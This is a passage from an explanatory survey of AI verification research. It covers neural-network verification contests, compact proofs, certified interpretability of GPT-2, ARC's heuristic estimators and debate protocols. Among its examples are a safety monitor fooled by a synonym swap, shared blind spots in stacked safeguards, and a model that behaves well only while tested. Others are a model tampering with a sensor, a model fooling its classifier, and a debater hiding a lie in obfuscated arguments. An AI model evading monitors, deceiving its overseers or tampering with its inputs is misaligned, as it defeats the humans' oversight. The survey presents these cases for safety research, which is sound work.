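| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 each | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proved) |

An answer can be a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property being checked, and every answer for traffic signs was one. The 94% figure is not the share of questions that a verifier would answer in practice, because the people who submitted benchmarks chose the questions, and some removed those that a simple method could answer. The yearly shares do not measure progress, because the benchmarks change between contests. There were 25 in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The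 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 30 in 2026. The organisers are considering fixed benchmarks to measure progress.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network trained this way in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label survives changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the images. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% of the images. It ran out of time on 14% of them, compared with 7% for the narrower network.

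The verifiers are part of the trusted base. They must supply any counterexample they report, but they don't have to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds. The organisers usually discover a false report of a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They penalised the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. This could be a real advance or a bug, and the benchmark provides little evidence either way because its designers had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeds. Requiring checkable proofs is one of the organisers' long-term goals.

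Rounding is another weakness of these proofs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round. A network can therefore behave slightly differently from its mathematical description. If the description only barely satisfies a property, whether the running network does too may depend on the software that runs it.

AI has changed this field too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with 3,108 answers and no penalties. Vibecheck doesn't produce checkable proofs either, so its lack of penalties is the same kind of evidence that testing provides.

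The networks in the competition are still much smaller than frontier language models. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The vision transformers, which are closer in architecture to language models, are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16. Their designers also kept them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. Even so, the best tool apart from ACT left 77 of 200 questions open.

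### Compact proofs

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs in the chosen regions, and proving it for one photo after another will never cover all photos. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved statements about a model's average accuracy over all its possible inputs. Running the model on every input always gives this average, but they wanted much shorter proofs. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement, to find them.

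Their models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, here with K = 4. Each model is a transformer with a single attention layer, which gives each number a weight and combines information from the numbers in those proportions. The team trained 151 models from different random seeds, which gave them different starting parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

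All the models had learned much the same algorithm. The attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so a number five higher than another gets almost 500 times its weight. The model then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

Each proof combines a calculation with a theorem. The calculation takes a model's weights and returns a number, and the theorem states that, for any model with this architecture, the number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The theorem needs to be proved only once, so the length of the proof for a given model is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

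The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 sequences, about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention only mixes information. If the model is right on every sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it is also right on sequences that mix several other values. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64^4 to the order of 64^3. Even shorter proofs use the algorithm the model learned. It gives very little attention to numbers well below the largest, so a proof can treat those numbers as a group and assume the worst case for the whole group.

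| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different values | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention pattern and the path that bypasses attention | 2^21 | 61.0% |

Checking sequences with at most three different values takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Grouping the smaller numbers reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

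Part of this loss has the same cause as the loose interval for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). One can bound a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below with little computation by minimizing each function separately and adding the minima. But the minima may occur at different values of y, although y must be the same in both functions. Gross and colleagues reduce the error by averaging g over z, which leaves a function of y alone, and moving that average from g to f. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

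The team tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the one with three values, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the model and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation, since an explanation that leaves out something important will give a poor bound.

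Such a grade would be useful. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two teams published valid-looking but contradictory explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and judged compact proofs promising. Their judgment was not fully independent, because Jaburi had written up one of the proofs for Gross and colleagues.

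### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle to scaling compact proofs is the part of the network that nobody can explain. In the Max-of-K models, multiplying several weight matrices gives a table of how strongly each number attends to every other number. One simple pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, accounts for almost all of this table. The next strongest pattern is about 600 times weaker, so leaving out the remainder does little harm.

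Calculating the table takes many operations, however, so Gross and colleagues also tried to simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduces only a small error, but if nothing is known about how the errors combine, the error bound has to cover the worst case. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proved accuracy was too low to be useful.

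A worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical error. A thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, because most of them cancel, but a proof that cannot use any fact about the signs has to allow for 1,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why errors do not build up from layer to layer. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, though these estimates would not be proofs.

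Their models also had only one layer and lacked two standard components of language models, and no attempt to shorten the proof for part of the algorithm succeeded. Work on compact proofs has therefore shown that understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, but not that this is possible for a network anyone would want to deploy.

### Guarantees inside GPT-2

In 2026, two teams in Munich combined verification and interpretability in pretrained language models. They tried to prove that an explanation of a model holds for inputs similar to the one studied, rather than using the explanation to shorten a proof about the model.

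Many explanations of language models come from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that translates a layer's activity into features with readable labels. These explanations can be fragile. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which replacing a word in a request with a synonym changed the dominant features from ones about growing a pathogen culture to ones about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on these features would have let the request through.

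Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2's activity at a layer and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, for every point in a region around a sentence. At layer 1, the typical bound was below 1 for every value in the layer. But swapping in synonyms changed GPT-2's own activity by similar amounts, so a bound of this size gives little assurance. Later layers were worse, and attacks confirmed that the differences there were real, not just a result of loose bounds. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to also minimize the verifier's bound cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. GPT-2's own sensitivity may be part of the reason, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

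Each guarantee covers only one layer. The verifier cannot yet track a region of inputs through the whole model, so each proof starts from a region that the researchers construct around the layer's activity. The proof is about whether an explanation is accurate at that layer, not whether the model's answer is safe.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, keeps attending most to the same word when the input changes slightly. Earlier research had classified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Under a tiny change, one head provably kept attending most to the same word on all 60 test sentences, but the other did so on only one. The earlier analysis did not reveal this difference because it looked at single inputs.

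These bounds are proven for the first layer, but results for the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but these checks don't rule out that the error term is too small. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Random sampling and attacks had found no violation in 91% of cases, so the method may have failed to certify many cases that have no violation.

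The regions were also very small. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The changes the team allowed were only 3% to 7% of the distance from a token's embedding to its nearest neighbour. No other sentence lies inside such a region, so apart from the original sentence, the certificate covers only points that no user could type.

### Why "harmless" is harder to state than robustness

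Local robustness can be specified without defining what a stop sign looks like. A person labels one photo, and the property only requires the network to give that label to pictures that look almost identical.

This shortcut doesn't work for text, because a small change can alter the right answer. If a user changes "15 mg" to "50 mg" in a question about a dose, a good answer should change too. Distance between embeddings is a poor guide to which changes matter. A popular way to make models easier to certify is to limit how much the output can change for a given change in the embeddings. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) objects that these limits concern distances between embeddings instead of the text itself, and that they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks require.

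A proof could instead try to cover every text up to a certain length. If the verifier can only run the model and look at its answers, the work grows in proportion to the number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A practical proof needs a set of texts with a short description, such as a grammar, and a way to analyse the model on the whole set at once.

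The sentence classifiers at VNN-COMP show the compromises this involves. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers took such a question, generated rewordings with the same meaning and used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in 30-dimensional space. They drew the smallest box that contained all these points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A rewording they did not generate may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Most points inside the box correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples may include many that no user could produce. The proofs also cover only the classifier's 4,000 parameters, not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

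The designers of this classifier at least knew the correct output. A language model can answer with any of an enormous number of texts, and somebody would have to specify which are harmless. Whether a text is harmless depends on what readers do with it, as in Dickson's example of misinformation.

Developers could use a second network to flag harmful answers and try to prove that the language model never produces an answer that this network would flag. Even with such a proof, the language model could still produce harmful answers that the second network fails to flag.

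## Heuristic arguments where proofs are too long

A large language model might be harmless on every possible input even if no one can prove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, expects formal proof to be impossible for many questions about modern machine learning. Its researchers instead look for heuristic arguments, which are structured estimates that explain why a statement is probably true and may change in light of new considerations. Gross and colleagues also moved toward heuristic arguments when worst-case bounds made some of their compact proofs useless.

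SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, a program that scrambles any input into 256 bits that look random. Some 512-bit input almost certainly produces 256 zeros, but nobody can prove it. If the outputs behave like random ones, each input has a 2^-256 chance of producing all zeros, so about 2^256 of the 2^512 possible inputs should do so. The obvious proof would be an example, but finding one would take far too long by any known method.

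*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses a similar example. It explains that estimates are much easier than proofs because an estimate only has to account for the structure people have noticed so far, while a proof has to rule out every coincidence that could make the statement false.

### Estimates that new arguments can revise

A heuristic estimator is a program that receives a precisely defined quantity, along with any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, whereas an estimator returns a guess even without any arguments. Its default rule is the presumption of independence. If no argument gives a reason to think that two events are related, it multiplies their probabilities:

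```
P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)
```

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rule with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

Someone may then point out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the estimate again. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by 32%, to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

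The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. If it overlooks the fact that one of the two numbers is always even, it predicts with probability 1 that both are prime for infinitely many x. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that an estimator's probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked a relationship.

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

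Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against harmful requests, each of which misses 1% of them. A request succeeds only if all three miss it. If the failures are independent, 0.01³ of harmful requests succeed, or one in a million. If all three safeguards miss exactly the same requests, 1% succeed, which is 10,000 times as many. Someone who knows just the three failure rates can prove only that between 0 and 1% of harmful requests succeed.

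The exact formula shows what is missing:

```
P(all fail) = P(first fails)
            · P(second fails, given that the first fails)
            · P(third fails, given that the first two fail)
```

The safeguards' individual failure rates give only the first factor. Finding the other two requires an explanation of what makes each safeguard fail and how often those causes occur together.

| What the explanation establishes | Estimate that all three fail |
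|---|---|
| No relationship between the failures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The first two safeguards always fail together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three miss half of the requests in one rare language, which make up 1% of the total, and their failures are otherwise independent | About 1 in 800 |
| All three always fail together | 1 in 100 |

An explanation might support the lowest figure by showing that one safeguard checks the request, another the answer and the third the model's internal activity, and that an attack that defeats one is no more likely to defeat the others. The third row is more plausible if the company trained all three on the same English examples. Safety assessments have a similar problem when several pieces of evidence share a flaw.

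An estimator would start from one in a million and revise that figure when somebody pointed out the language problem. If nobody did, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, without any warning. A company should therefore not treat the default figure as a safety bound.

### What the estimates are for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly intends to use heuristic arguments to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which a second AI system classifies the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would estimate the probability of a catastrophic verdict and train the model to reduce it. Random sampling is impractical if that verdict is very rare. For example, if a catastrophic verdict requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability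 is 10^-18, and measuring it directly would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about three million.

Adversarial training, the usual remedy for rare failures, requires developers to find an input that triggers the failure. An estimate based on the model's structure might reveal the danger without one. This could help with a model that behaves well until it recognises that it is no longer being tested. The scheme still depends on the classifier, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the classifier could learn to fool it.

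The other intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu, then at ARC, discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). This means explaining why a model behaves well on ordinary inputs, then flagging any input on which it appears to behave well for a different reason. For example, a model that monitors a reactor might normally report a safe temperature because the sensor shows one. If it one day reports a safe temperature because it has tampered with the sensor, the report looks the same but has a different cause.

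This use is much less developed. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner".

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probabilities of rare events on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to the computation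 needed for only 65,536 runs.

One group of methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled mostly from those, and gave each sample a smaller weight to correct for the bias. The best method based on independence recorded the model's internal activity just before the output and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

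Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than the independence-based approach. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the latter because it does not require finding an input that triggers the rare output. For a model that computes SHA-256, nobody could find such an input, but the probability of a given output is easy to estimate.

Their score could not handle estimates of exactly zero, and many estimates were zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark with a score that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the independence-based method overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

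The overestimates occur because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. For example, a number drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, although it determines the square completely. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older independence-based method did better because it tended to make the safer error of overestimating. Their method also assumes independence, though more explicitly, and it badly underestimated some probabilities.

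These experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. The harmful behaviour that worries ARC is more likely to involve long answers or plans, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC gave its research a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some "mechanistic" estimator can match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the network and need not make sense to people. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every kind of network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

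ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, the estimator must never treat inputs it has not examined as similar to those it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output over a million inputs is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate only 0.0001, because it would still use 0 for the untested inputs. This seems perverse if the network always returns 1, but ARC expects such a network to have a short explanation that would correct the estimate. The benefit of the rule is that good behavior on the tested inputs is not enough to give a model a favorable estimate.

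The clearest results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and between two and twelve hidden layers. It estimates each network's average output over random inputs by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of values it receives, instead of running inputs through the network.

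A single neuron shows the principle. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output of ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Suppose the input is the sum of two values that each have a standard deviation of 1. The average output depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the two values | Standard deviation of the sum | Average output |
|---|---|---|
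| Independent | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Always equal | 2 | 0.80 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm therefore tracks correlations as well as averages. More detailed versions also track relationships among three or four neurons at a time, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. These summary quantities are called cumulants. Tracking more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

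For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would have needed around 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations to match the mean squared error of the best versions. With four hidden layers, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as many. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but their current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

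ARC most needs an advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the network returned 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and gave their algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error was below 30% of the true probability even for events as rare as one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. The comparison has to use relative error because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, guessing zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. For an event with a probability of one in 570,000, that guess is off by less than two millionths.

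### Objections and ARC's answers

Nobody has yet defined a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six desirable properties, including that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates, that proofs constrain the estimates, and that irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

Even a simple candidate estimator can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose an estimator always takes the midpoint between the proven upper and lower bounds on a quantity. If nothing has been proved about statements A and B, it gives probability ½ to each of four cases: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one case must hold. ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator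 should also be unable to predict its own errors. The later goal of matching sampling gives ARC a practical test to use before there is an agreed definition.

Valid arguments can also mislead when someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown numbers, half of them +1 and half −1. An estimator with no further information puts their sum at 0, which is correct. Someone who proves the value of every +1 but says nothing about the others raises the estimate to 500, although every proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues give a three-number version and accept that even an ideal estimator would have this weakness. They hope that for well-understood questions there is some argument strong enough to keep the estimate near the right value, whatever misleading arguments anyone adds.

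ARC's newer plan avoids relying on arguments from interested parties. An algorithm would track the network's training and build the explanation along the way, using about as much computation as the training itself. The estimator would not check the explanation, which ARC considers acceptable because accuracy would be guaranteed on average over the randomness of training. But users would have to trust the algorithm that produced the explanation, whereas they can safely accept a certificate from anyone because the checker verifies it. ARC suggests that checkable explanations might be possible if the estimator's running time were multiplied by the number of parameters, which would make it a billion times as long for a model with a billion parameters.

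Another reason to watch the training is that inspecting the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's workings could be disguised in this way, no analysis of its weights alone would be reliable.

ARC responds to the worry about overlooked relationships with the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that whenever a reasonable estimate turns out to be badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could point out. Even if the principle is true, people might rely on an estimate before anyone finds the reason it is wrong.

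The method has also not worked on any large trained network. Training selects weights that do a job well, so they no longer resemble random ones, and the 2026 results do not apply to them. Wu and colleagues propose separating the structure that training adds from the remaining randomness, but leave the details to future work. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, reports that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters is not yet easy.

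Depth makes estimation difficult even in untrained networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with prizes of at least $100,000, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest networks are 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, according to *Predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, a contestant. That is well beyond the depth at which the most detailed versions of ARC's method began to do worse than sampling.

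ARC answers that methods for random networks are a necessary first step. Its returning executive director calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. The researcher who said anomaly detection was on the back burner also admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it in an estimate. The same researcher writes that finding good toy examples would be a great success, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

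## Theorems about debate and interactive proofs

Compact proofs and heuristic arguments both start from a model's weights. Researchers can instead prove something about the procedure that checks the model's answers, without examining the model. As with a proof checker, users then don't have to trust the model.

### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may lie. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind woman that her two balls, which look the same to her, are red and green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two different colours always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, even a powerful prover can only guess, and will be wrong half the time. The chance that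 a liar passes ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

Such a procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability called the soundness error. Sceptics who want more confidence can repeat the procedure with fresh random choices, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). In the example, those choices must also stay secret, because a liar who sees them in a mirror behind the woman can pass every round. Her coin and her privacy are therefore part of the trusted base.

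In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs let a verifier running in polynomial time check the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. Polynomial time means that the verifier's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes questions that may take exponentially long to answer, such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

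### Models that prove their own answers

A test score shows how often a model is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then defend it to a verifier in an interactive proof. The verifier is a hand-written algorithm that people have proved sound, so nobody has to trust a second trained model.

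Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and two lines of arithmetic are enough to prove it:

```
18 · 14 = 252   and   18 · 11 = 198
4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18
```

The first line shows that 18 divides both 252 and 198. The second shows that any number that divides both must also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger. This proof needs only one message and has no soundness error. Proofs for harder questions may need many rounds and have a small soundness error.

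If the verifier accepts a share β of a model's answers and has soundness error s, the model is right on at least β − s of the questions. With β at 95% and s at 0.1%, that is 94.9%. The share β is an average over one distribution of questions and may fall when the questions change. But s applies to every question and every model, so if a model gives wrong answers to an unfamiliar kind of question, the verifier will usually reject them.

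After a rejection, the user can ask the model to try again, but a soundness error of 0.1% is too high for unlimited attempts. A model that always lies could have a 63% chance of getting a false answer accepted at least once in a thousand attempts. More rounds per attempt would solve this, since 30 rounds that each catch a lie half the time bring the soundness error below one in a billion.

Amit and colleagues describe training such a model either by having it imitate records of successful proofs or by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. The guarantee applies only if somebody has proved the verifier sound.

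### Why human judgement is harder to check

Nobody can write a sound verifier for "this research plan is safe", because the right answer depends on human judgement. Theorists model the human as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's result fails in general for computations that consult an oracle. His proof translates a computation into algebra, which requires knowing the computation's rules, and nobody has such rules for human judgement.

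A second prover can help because the verifier can check the two provers against each other, like suspects trying to cover up a crime. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes this as the original intuition from the 1980s. In AI debate, the two provers hear each other and compete. A second prover may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover methods to computations that consult an oracle.

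### Debate between unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. The debaters, Alice and Bob, each give an answer and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner of this zero-sum game.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob challenges her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and she has to split that figure in the same way.

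| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 76 to 88 | 3 | 2 |
| 83 to 88 | 2 | 1 |
| 86 to 88 | 1 | 0 |
| 88 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check a few additions and see that 88 is not prime. A debate over all the numbers up to 2^64 would take 64 splits.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Without a debate, the same kind of judge could handle only questions whose answers have a short, easily checked justification. In the proof, the debate is a game in which Alice and Bob take turns making statements and the judge's final check decides who wins. Every PSPACE question is equivalent to asking whether Alice can win a game of this kind whatever Bob says.

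This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Bob has to know the true counts to choose the right half each time. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of for computing them takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers up to 2^n, which is about 10^30 steps when n is 200. They called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy and said the proposal rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

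"AI safety via debate" reports a first experiment that was encouraging but simple. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, whereas a debater who uses words can make things up.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

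Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with people, described how a dishonest debater can exploit an honest opponent's limited computing power. Suppose the debaters are asked whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.

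Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and widely used encryption depends on its difficulty. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right and lose the debate. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. It also arose in the experiments with people, though nobody had set it up.

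### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is the simplest version of the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice writes out every step of the reasoning that leads to her answer, including what a human would say wherever a step calls for human judgement. Bob works through the same steps and points to the first one that is wrong. The judge examines only that step.

They proved that an honest debater can win in this way with little more work than it takes to answer the question properly, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements per debate stays fixed however long the reasoning is. They also proved versions for human judgements that vary at random and for answers that a debater has to find and then justify, and they formalised the main theorem for the random case in Lean.

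Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to show all her work. If she skips the contents of the ten ranges, Bob can point to the gap. But some correct answers have no justification that anyone could write out in full, so the protocol cannot establish them. Alice can also win with a false argument if human judges wrongly approve the flawed step.

Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. If Alice had written a large change to a program, she would have to document it in enough detail to answer every possible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, the debaters avoided this work by examining only the disputed parts.

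### Letting Bob be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to subclaims but no longer requires Bob to find the false one:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to them, including how likely they are to be true together.
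4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimate for a claim conflicts with his estimates for its subclaims, or with the human's verdict, and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. She loses if she predicted wrongly. She also gets a starting reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

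Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false, so his rejection of the main claim is consistent. If Alice bets that one of the 90% figures is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing. In a code review, Bob can therefore doubt a program without finding the bug, and Alice has to supply convincing tests.

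The theorem compares Alice's expected rewards. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation:

```
Alice always honest:   reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)
any other Alice:       reward ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η
```

If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, the first line holds against any Bob for nearly all questions. She always challenges the estimate furthest from the truth. A dishonest Bob must eventually contradict himself or the human judge. Because rewards grow with each level, the last penalty outweighs everything he gained earlier.

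The second line is harder to prove. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. They start with equal probabilities and correct them wherever Alice could detect an error, then show that this takes only a limited number of corrections. But each correction uses the true answer, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a usable way to build him, and training would have to find him by other means.

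Bob may also have to be very large. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, an honest Alice earns at least 1/32. If she is right only 90% of the time, she earns at most 0.9/32 plus η, so η must be below about 0.003 for honesty to earn more. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 1/η², which is then above 100,000. Another factor, 2^(3q) for q subclaims, is about a billion when q is ten.

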